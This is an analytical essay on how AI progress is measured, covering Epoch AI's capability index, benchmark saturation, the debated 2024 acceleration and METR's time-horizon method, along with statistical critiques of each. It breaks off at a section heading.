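People keep using a benchmark as long as current models score neither near zero nor near the maximum. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers turn to a harder one. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. For its own collection, it looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. Current models therefore influence which tests exist and which remain in use, a dependence called benchmark endogeneity.

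A collection that favours unsaturated tests will also favour recent ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists 17 benchmarks released in the eight years from 2016 to 2023 and 22 released in the fifteen months from April 2024, though test-makers also became more productive. Lists of historical milestones are similarly concentrated near their compilers' own time.

Endogeneity can also make progress seem to speed up in popular charts of how long AI systems took to pass famous benchmarks. The times on these charts fall from many years to a few months. If every year brought four new benchmarks, and AI systems always passed them after one, two, four and eight years, the times would still appear to fall. A chart drawn in 2026 can include only benchmarks that systems have already passed, so a benchmark from 2025 would appear only if it took a year.

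| Benchmarks from | Years taken by those passed by 2026 | Average on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3.75 years |
| 2021 | 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 years |
| 2024 | 1, 2 | 1.5 years |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 year |

The average falls by almost three-quarters although nothing has sped up. A test from 2024 can't have taken more than two years to saturate, just as the gap after a milestone can't exceed the milestone's age. The chart-maker could avoid this by also showing the tests that no system has passed yet. The time to saturation also depends on the starting level, since a test on which the best model already scores 40% will usually saturate sooner than one on which it scores 2%.

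Famous benchmarks are also a small and unusual sample. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected data on 3,765 benchmarks from across computer vision and language processing. A large fraction quickly approached saturation, as the famous ones did. But many others never came into wide use, so few people measured progress on them. Gains also tended to come in unforeseen bursts. The smooth, rapid climb on a well-known chart is therefore only one of several patterns a benchmark can follow. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether these patterns have changed since.

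### From scores to capabilities

To measure progress over more than a couple of years, Epoch AI has to join tests that cover different ranges. It does this with item response theory, which psychologists developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. The central formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α, also called discrimination, sets how sharply the score rises as capability passes D. The S-shaped link function σ turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1.

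Turning the formula round gives the gap from the score:

α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis gives the example of two models that score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The log-odds of those scores are about 2 and −1, so the models are 3 units apart.

The same two scores imply a different gap in capability if the benchmark's slope is different. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Two models that scored 27% and 88% would be about 14 ECI points apart on ARC-AGI and 38 points apart on WeirdML.

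The slope also determines how quickly models saturate a benchmark. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, this takes about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A series of new benchmarks with steep slopes would therefore saturate in quick succession even if the rate of progress stayed the same, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns against interpreting this as acceleration.

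Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores. It links the tests through models that were scored on more than one of them.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

Let the easy test have difficulty 0 and slope 1. The old model then has a capability of 0 and the middle model a capability of 2. If the hard test also has slope 1, its difficulty is one unit above the middle model's capability, or 3. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3. The old and new models are now on one scale, although they never took the same test.

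But if the hard test has a slope of 2, the middle model's 27% puts it only half a unit below the test's difficulty, and the new model's capability is 2.5. Its lead over the middle model has halved without any change in the scores. The slope can't be determined from one shared model, but it could be if a second model had taken both tests.

The real data have many such gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, to estimate 253 unknowns. Lewis points out that a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people. The closest human equivalent to the ECI is vertical scaling, in which psychologists link tests for different school years to track children's progress. This is notoriously difficult, and the same children's progress can seem to speed up or stall depending on the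 method.

### What the data fix and what the link function decides

The scale's zero point and unit are set by convention. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the gaps between them stay the same. Multiplying every slope by a number and dividing every capability and difficulty by that number doesn't change the predictions either. The original paper fixed the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65 instead of the present 150.

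As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, these conventions don't affect the relative sizes of the steps between models. Those depend on both the scores and the link function. For a single benchmark, the next table compares the logistic link, which the ECI uses, with a clipped linear link, under which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stays flat. The unit is the gain in capability that raises the score from 50% to 73% under each link.

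| Rise in score | Gain with logistic link | Gain with clipped linear link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.3 |

Under the logistic link, a model that moves from 88% to 95% has improved about as much as one that moves from 50% to 73%, but under the clipped linear link it has improved less than a third as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted both links to the real scores. The R-squared was 0.864 for the logistic link and 0.868 for the clipped linear one, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well, so the data give little reason to choose either.

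More data could settle which link function to use, as it did in chess. According to Lewis, the Elo system originally used a link function based on the bell curve, but chess switched to the logistic because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the old curve predicted. The two curves differ mainly at extreme odds, where AI benchmarks provide little usable evidence because scores near 0% and 100% are noisy.

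For most purposes the choice of link does little harm. Lewis thinks another reasonable link would change the gap between two neighbouring models but not the broad picture. He finds that ECI scores correlate with the models' ranks at about 0.97. The ECI chart would therefore look much the same if it showed only the models' order, so its tidy appearance is poor evidence that the distances between them are right.

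The curve linking capability to score matters more near 0% and 100%. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. To prevent this, Epoch AI lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9% before fitting. On its own, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI puts a model 33 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas a limit of 99% would put it 22 points above. Epoch changed its fitting method in 2026, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new version as giving better-justified error ranges. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the new version's results depend noticeably on the limit chosen.

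The formula also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. This assumption matters far more than the choice between two similar curves. If AI progress slowed while test-makers wrote benchmarks that separate models over ever narrower ranges, scores could keep rising as fast as before. Lewis accepts that the mathematics can distinguish this from steady progress, but only because it takes the shape of the curve as known. Statistical methods such as Mokken scaling let each benchmark have its own curve shape, but they recover only the order of the models.

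### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch's main finding from the index is that progress sped up in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line with one bend to the capability scores of models that set a record when they were released. The best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 after, which is 1.95 times as fast. When sparser data from before 2023 was included, the bend moved to the middle of 2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7.

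When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated data, it usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress for all models within two or three months. But it also produced false detections in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. The researchers recommended it only for flagging possible accelerations for further study. The real data also fell just short of the ratio of 2 that they had set as the threshold for a detection.

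A later analysis by Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that growth sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, again in April 2024. Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023, and the table published with the finding shows why. GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, scored 109, with an error range of 89 to 116. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 in April 2024. A straight line between the two rises 8 points a year. If GLaM's true score was at the bottom of its range, the line rises 16 points a year and the acceleration disappears. If it was at the top, the line rises 5 points a year and the acceleration is larger than Epoch reported. This check is crude, because the errors of different models are related and the real fit uses more than two points, but it shows how much the finding depends on the growth estimated for the slower years before April 2024.

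The best evidence comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of four measures, in which only WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data that had not been used to fit them. On the other three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held under all four ways Epoch prepared the data, including one that fills in the days between releases so that frequent releases aren't mistaken for rapid progress.

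The separate lines may also explain why the bend comes five months before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was released in September 2024. A line with a bend can't jump, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump in capability, the best-fitting line would have to bend upward before they arrived.

Time horizons also show an acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, as does an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch suggests that WeirdML shows no acceleration because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. Epoch adds that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers have made a special effort. Progress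 in other kinds of work may have accelerated less or not at all.

### Lewis's axis-rotation hypothesis

Lewis offers a different explanation, based on the many new benchmarks that arrived with the first reasoning models and suited their strengths. He suggests that these tests shifted the index towards measuring reasoning, so that from 2024 it tracked something on which models were improving faster. The 22 recent benchmarks in the original paper fit this timing, since the earliest came out in April 2024, the month of the bend.

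Suppose that models gain 1 unit of language skill and 3 units of reasoning skill every year, both before and after 2024. An index that gives language three-quarters of the weight and reasoning one quarter rises 1.5 units a year. If the weights swap in 2024, the index then rises 2.5 units a year, or 1.67 times as fast, although neither skill has sped up. The ECI's implicit weights depend on which benchmarks separate models, and after 2024 more and more of those were reasoning tests.

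The choice of tests can affect how models rank on the ECI because the index gives each model a single score, even though models have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Claude's scores would therefore rise if more coding tests were added to the index and fall if more image tests were.

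Lewis's main evidence is that benchmarks from 2024 onward have steeper slopes, with on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Epoch's original method included regularization, a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero so that sparse data don't produce extreme values. When Lewis turned it off, the ratio rose to about 2. A steep slope does not by itself exaggerate progress, because the formula converts a given rise in score into a smaller gain in capability when the slope is steeper, as it did for the new model in the three-model example. But Lewis would expect steeper slopes if the axis had turned, because the fit would have absorbed the change partly as higher capability for the newer models and partly as higher discrimination for the newer tests.

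He finds some support in the other measures. WeirdML has a low slope and shows no acceleration. It is a single benchmark, so its mix of tests never changed. In the mathematics index, the only test from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the rest, and the bend seems smaller than in the ECI. A smaller change in discrimination would then go with a smaller change in pace, though he adds that he may be seeing what he wants to see. He also argues that METR's tasks combine an older, less discriminating set with a newer one, so time horizons could have the same fault and would not be independent confirmation.

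The steeper slopes of newer benchmarks are suggestive, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. As he says, the slopes are equally compatible with an axis that never moved. Test-makers may have written tests that separate models more sharply, and the formula may have corrected for that as it should. Most of the scores also belong to recent models, which are at the floor or ceiling of many older benchmarks, and a test whose scores all lie near its floor or ceiling can appear to have a low slope. Lewis chose the start of 2024 as a dividing line somewhat arbitrarily and had to look up some of the release dates himself. The two benchmarks in Epoch's example go against the average, since steep ARC-AGI dates from 2019 and shallow WeirdML from 2025. ARC-AGI tests reasoning, however, so a test's subject may matter rather than its date.

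The lack of acceleration on WeirdML doesn't show whether Lewis or Epoch is right either. Lewis expects it because the test stayed the same, and Epoch can explain it by how developers trained their models.

In the two-skill example, the same swap of weights could produce all of Epoch's 1.95-fold acceleration only if reasoning improved about 4.6 times as fast as language, both before and after 2024. That seems unlikely for the earlier period, when models were not yet trained to reason at length. Researchers could check this using scores on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems from 2021. Perhaps the most likely outcome is that a smaller change in the weights accounts for part of the acceleration.

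This problem can arise even if developers don't cheat. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared benchmarks on which AI companies publish results with ones they don't mention, to see whether companies were tuning their models to the tests they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, equivalent to less than three months' progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. But even if no company has trained for a test, its designer may have created it to tell reasoning models apart.

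### Refits and simulations that could decide

The most direct check would be to refit the index with a fixed set of benchmarks. If AI capabilities in general began improving faster, the bend should appear in tests written before 2024 and in tests that need little reasoning. If what the index measures changed instead, the bend should appear only when the fit includes the newer reasoning tests. Lewis did not try this because he expected that removing benchmarks from such sparse data would add noise that might hide even a real bend, so failing to find one would prove nothing.

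Researchers could get around this by filling in missing scores instead of removing more. They could run older models, many of which are still available, on the 2025 benchmarks. The results would help estimate the slopes that link the old tests to the new ones. But they would not make the old tests harder, so a fixed set would also need some benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty, on which neither GPT-4 nor the latest models score near the minimum or maximum.

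Two existing checks don't show whether the bend in the index depends on the balance between reasoning and other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* refitted the index 100 times with some benchmarks dropped at random. The overall rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits, with a median of 0.54, so it does not depend on a few particular tests. But random removal leaves that balance roughly unchanged, and the check covered the overall rate, not the bend. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but these take their difficulties and slopes from the general index, so any distortion in the general slopes would carry over.

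Simulation could test the hypothesis without any new scores. In the original paper's simulations, each model had a single capability and new benchmarks became steadily harder, so the mix of skills the index measured could not change. A better test would give the simulated models two skills that grow at constant rates, add a wave of reasoning benchmarks in 2024, and run Epoch's procedure unchanged. If the procedure regularly reported an acceleration close to the 1.95-fold one found in the real data, that finding would be weak evidence of a general speed-up. If it reported only a 1.1-fold or 1.2-fold acceleration, most of the real one would need another explanation. The growth rates for the two skills would have to come from real scores, because freely chosen rates could produce either result.

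Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have put the record at about 168 in November 2026. The top of the scale is its least settled part. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit probably overstates how difficult those benchmarks are. Epoch refits the whole scale as scores arrive, so the size of this step may change when other models take the same tests.

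## Measuring AI by the time its tasks take humans

METR times skilled people on each task and treats tasks that take them longer as harder, whereas Epoch AI works out how difficult its tests are from the scores of AI systems. METR gives each AI system's result as a length of time, which it can calculate without knowing how any other system did.

### From a stopwatch to a doubling time

The original version of the method, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest were 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people a minute to 30 hours. A typical HCAST task of about an hour is writing a script that converts data from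 one format to another. The other seven, from RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

METR's staff timed themselves on the SWAA tasks, and contractors with about five years of relevant experience attempted the longer tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

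Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running code, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fitted one curve to each system's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function Epoch uses in its index. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's time horizon. METR gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks so that these families wouldn't dominate the result.

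Finally, METR plotted the logarithms of the horizons against the systems' release dates and fitted a straight line. The result, published in March 2025, was the seven-month doubling time. A later version of the paper, which adds OpenAI's o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. This is slightly faster than the fitted rate because o3 lies above the line.

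### Reading o1's 39 minutes

OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. METR's estimates at an 80% success rate are about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6 if the logarithms are to base 2. With that value, the formula makes these predictions for o1:

| Human time of the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 86% |
| 8 minutes | 80% |
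| 20 minutes | 65% |
| 39 minutes | 50% |
| 78 minutes | 35% |
| 5 hours | 14% |

For the eight-hour research problems it predicts 10%, and o1 actually succeeded in 7% of its attempts.

The 39 minutes is how long the tasks take people, not how long o1 works on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that o1 has an even chance on every 39-minute task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Human time can therefore be used to predict roughly how many tasks of a given length a system will solve, but is much less useful for predicting which ones.

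Applying the same method to the contractors gives them a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low, because its bonuses for success encouraged people to abandon hard tasks for easier ones. A system with a longer horizon than the contractors is therefore not necessarily better at the work.

METR also found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the formula makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon when β is constant. Any two success rates would then give the same doubling time, so the agreement shows only that β changed little between 2019 and 2025.

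### Whether the method builds in the trend

METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in growth over time. Task selection is a more serious possible source of circularity, since METR chose the tasks. In AXRP's *47*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein says the first version of the chart, from December 2024, covered only that year's systems and showed horizons doubling every four months. METR then asked whether the trend extended into the past. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not do any of the longer tasks, so METR had to write the SWAA tasks to measure them. METR wrote these tasks without running any AI systems on them, and afterwards removed only five that more than one person had failed.

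This gave the trend a real chance to fail. On the longer tasks alone, the horizons of systems from 2023 and 2024 had doubled about every six months. Extending that rate backwards from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of just under one second. METR measured two seconds, so the prediction was off by a factor of a little over two, for a period in which the horizon grew about 120-fold. The six-month estimate was uncertain, so some of this accuracy was luck, but a task-writer who had not seen any AI results could not have arranged it. Rein had not expected a steady trend, because he thought progress would depend on arbitrary decisions by AI companies.

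METR also had to choose a measure of difficulty. If its researchers had tried dozens and kept whichever gave the straightest line, the fit would be circular. When AXRP asked Rein about this, he said that METR had looked at some alternatives but had certainly not tried them all. He also gave reasons for using human time that don't depend on the trend. Many benchmarks already measure how much expertise a problem needs, but AI systems could answer math olympiad questions while still struggling with fairly ordinary errands, so METR wanted a measure closer to the number of steps in a task.

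The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this could understate real differences in difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes for people who know how, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long, although far fewer people can do it. Rein agreed that human time leaves out this kind of difficulty and said METR intended it to.

Counting only successful attempts could also distort the trend. On long tasks, often fewer than half of the contractors' attempts succeeded, and the people who succeeded were probably faster than the average skilled person. METR therefore thinks its times for the longest tasks may be too short, in which case growth has been faster than it reported.

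### Why six points of score make one doubling

The formula also assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. The definition of a time horizon doesn't require this assumption, since with thousands of tasks of every length, METR could look for the length at which a system succeeded half the time. But METR has only a couple of hundred tasks, so it has to fit a curve to results from very different lengths, and an error in the curve's shape can move the 50% point.

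The data support the assumption fairly well overall. METR found an R-squared of about 0.8 between the average success rate of all systems on each task and the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. The wide range of task lengths raises this figure, since nearly every system is better at three-second tasks than at eight-hour ones.

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* plots the share of METR's tasks that each system completes, and the graph looks very much like METR's log-scale chart. Each six percentage points of raw score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so raising a constant to the power of the score gives nearly the same horizons without any curve-fitting. This makes it seem as though METR produced an exponential by putting an ordinary test score through an exponential formula.

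The figure of six points can be derived from the suite's range of task lengths. From 1 second to 30 hours is just under 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon brings another seventeenth of them, or about 6%, within reach. The next table compares such a suite with one whose tasks are spread evenly over the hours from 0 to 30, assuming for simplicity that a system solves every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

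| Time horizon | Score if tasks are even per doubling | Score if tasks are even per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 7% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 95% | 53% |

The same five systems make small, steady gains on one suite and rapidly accelerating gains on the other. METR's spacing of the tasks therefore determines whether the raw score rises in a straight line when the horizon grows exponentially, but it doesn't affect the horizons, which are the same for both suites.

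In a milestone list, the spacing of the items is the result, but METR's suite would have shown a different kind of growth if it had happened. If the horizon had risen from 2 seconds to 110 minutes by the same 18 minutes every year, the score on the evenly spaced suite would have risen from 6% to 60% in the first year and taken another five years to reach 76%. The real scores rose much more gradually, so the exponential growth in task length is a finding about the systems.

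Lewis accepts this. He calls the relationship between score and horizon an empirical finding, and says that anyone who dismisses it as an artefact needs an equally general explanation. His own explanation is that human completion time rises exponentially with difficulty, which he also uses to argue against treating hours as units of capability. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support this explanation. The times usually follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a log axis), and a more able person tends to be faster by a constant factor on all the questions.

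*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers to fix problems in METR's code. One repair took 5 minutes for a programmer who knew the code and 81 minutes for a contractor. It would count as an 81-minute task under METR's usual method, but a company that employed the first programmer would call it a 5-minute task.

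METR's researchers reply that they deliberately built the suite to span a wide range of task lengths, and that most of the experimental work went into showing how AI success depends on human time. They did not assume this link, and not every benchmark shows it. Many cover too narrow a range of lengths to reveal a trend, and on some, human time is a poor predictor of AI success, as METR found for questions about videos.

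The two sides largely agree, however, on how time relates to difficulty. One METR researcher compares a task to a shopping trip, made up of driving to the shop, buying things and driving back. If each step up in complexity combines several tasks from the level below, the time a human needs multiplies at every step. The same researcher guesses that doubling the horizon might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2, since the user has to step in half as often but has more to untangle each time. So even within METR, people don't assume that doubling a system's horizon makes it twice as useful.

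### A curve in place of the straight line

The two sides still took it for granted that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026. They used METR's newer suite of 228 tasks and its results for 26 AI systems. In place of log t, they put a flexible function f that they estimated from the data:

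log-odds of success = α − β·f(log t)

Each system has its own ability α, but all systems share β and f. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and its only other restriction is that it can't fall as tasks get longer. If difficulty rose by the same amount with each doubling of human time, the fitted f would be a straight line. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each system, which probably left too little data for each curve. A shared curve can use the results of all 26 systems.

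In a fuller version, Nguyen and Fithian let each task's difficulty lie above or below the curve. They also let tasks in the same family be harder or easier together, and let repeated attempts by one system at one task have similar results. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. The pattern METR describes for GPT-5 is therefore common, and six or eight attempts at a task provide much less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

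They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't say why the curve flattens there, but part of the reason may be how people spent their time. METR's researchers watched recordings of the contractors and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. One task may therefore have a longer human time than another simply because its instructions are longer, which would hardly slow an AI system down.

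A more flexible curve will always fit the data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian judged the curves by their predictions. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, estimated everything from four of the groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. They kept each family in a single group so that no curve was fitted to near-copies of the tasks it had to predict. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, which combined four ways of scoring errors with three ways of weighting tasks. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

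The curve does fit better than the straight line, but the improvement is limited. For most individual systems, the difference is within the margin of error, and the evidence for the curve comes from pooling the systems. Most of the improvement comes from six systems of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curve changes their estimated horizons considerably, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line produce nearly the same results.

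They also rescaled the estimated abilities, α, choosing only a zero point and a unit, to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The R-squared was 0.996, which is high even for two rising series. If the horizons were spread evenly over twelve doublings, the horizons implied by the rescaled abilities would typically differ from METR's by about 16%. METR's published horizons are closer to these rescaled abilities than to the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian calculated with their own curve.

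The reason is that a system's ability is estimated from its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of the suite. The straight-line method uses the same results, then converts ability to minutes at a constant rate. METR's chart may therefore mainly show ability, with the axis labelled in minutes. Lewis's shortcut works for a similar reason. In a model with a shared β, if every system attempts every task equally often, the estimate of a system's ability depends only on its number of successes. Raw scores, abilities and log horizons are then almost the same measurement in different units.

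Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and their results are compatible with it as an overall description, since the horizon rose from seconds to hours whichever curve one uses. But their results make it hard to treat all doublings as equal. Nearly four of the twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3 took the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, so about a third of the growth on the chart took place in a range where longer tasks were barely harder.

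The rise is also probably less smooth than it looks on METR's chart. Where difficulty rises little with task length, a small gain in ability moves the 50% point a long way. If ability grew steadily, the true horizon should have moved quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then slowed down. The straight-line method spreads this jump over a longer period. The assumption about log time therefore makes the points fit an exponential more closely, though it does not create the exponential.

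Extending the trend to tasks of weeks or months also assumes that f stays straight beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. If difficulty levelled off again, horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability. It could also rise steeply, which would make horizons stall. A method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change. Even within the current range, a doubling corresponds on average to only about 14 of the 228 tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

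### Where the short tasks end

As with the ECI, Lewis suspects that a change of tests caused the apparent acceleration of time horizons in 2024. The SWAA tasks make up about the easiest quarter of the suite, and HCAST supplies most of the rest. In his plot of raw score against release date, scores rise faster once systems pass about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

The explanation depends on how sharply each set of tasks separates strong systems from weak ones. An HCAST task is roughly a chain of small steps that must all go right. Suppose one system gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%, and that errors are independent. On single-step tasks, their scores differ by only five points. On a 20-step task, the first succeeds 12% of the time and the second 36%. Steady progress would raise scores slowly while systems were working through the SWAA tasks, and faster once they reached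 HCAST. Applying the same formula to both sets would make that steady progress look like an acceleration.

Some of METR's results fit this account. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two sets. It also reports a doubling time of 172 days for systems from 2023 to 2025 on the longer tasks alone, compared with 207 days for the whole suite since 2019. But that difference is within the margin of error, and it could also reflect faster progress in the later years.

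Lewis also reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers, rather than raises, its estimated horizon, by about 25%. This happens because METR's original method gives each system its own β. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. With a β shared by all systems, extra successes would almost certainly raise the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared β also predicted better than METR's original method on all but one of their 12 measures, so there is a good case for using it.

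The two sets were also timed differently. For SWAA, METR's staff used a program that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it as soon as they answered. For HCAST, outside contractors also had to familiarize themselves with the task. If this made the HCAST times twice as long relative to the SWAA times, one of the twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3 would disappear, and the doubling time would be about 9% longer. This is a modest change to the slope, which an error affecting all tasks equally would leave unchanged.

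The timing of the acceleration is a problem for Lewis's explanation. METR's original results show when the leading systems moved from one set to the other. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR tested the closest versions still available.

| AI system | Release | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% |
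| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 98% | 30% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 100% | 58% |

By March 2023, GPT-4 was solving almost all of the short tasks and nearly a quarter of the HCAST tasks. The HCAST score rose by only 7 points over the next 14 months, and then by 24 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. This speed-up happened entirely within HCAST, more than a year after the leading systems had solved almost all of the short tasks. A difference between the two sets of tasks could have made progress since 2023 look faster than earlier progress, but it can't explain why progress was slow in 2023 and fast in late 2024.

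The flat stretch is another possible explanation, but its effect is probably small. Many HCAST tasks take between 2 and 30 minutes and are about equally difficult, so a system that reached their level would begin to solve many of them at once. This could produce a burst in the scores without any burst in ability. However, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability account for this bunching and still match METR's horizons almost exactly.

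METR also saw signs of the acceleration before it added the short SWAA tasks, so joining SWAA to HCAST did not create it. On HCAST and RE-Bench alone, the doubling time was about six months for systems from 2023 and 2024 together, and about three months for those from 2024 alone. These estimates use only a handful of systems, and Rein told AXRP that fitting lines with bends to 10 or 15 points is "pretty sketchy". The acceleration may still be partly chance.

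## What happens to the trend when the tasks are changed

The longer trend and the 2024 acceleration both come from one collection of tasks, which METR could have put together differently. METR and other researchers have since tried many substitutions. Their results seem contradictory unless one considers how long the horizons are separately from how fast they grow.

Suppose that switching to another set of tasks multiplies an early system's horizon h₁ by c₁ and a later system's horizon h₂ by c₂. The number of doublings between them is then

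log₂(c₂h₂ / c₁h₁) = log₂(h₂ / h₁) + log₂(c₂ / c₁)

If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the last term is zero and only the level changes. If they differ, the doubling time also changes, most of all for trends with few doublings. Making the later horizon twice as long relative to the earlier one adds one doubling, which shortens the doubling time by 7% on a trend of 13 doublings but by 25% on a trend of three.

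### METR's revision of January 2026

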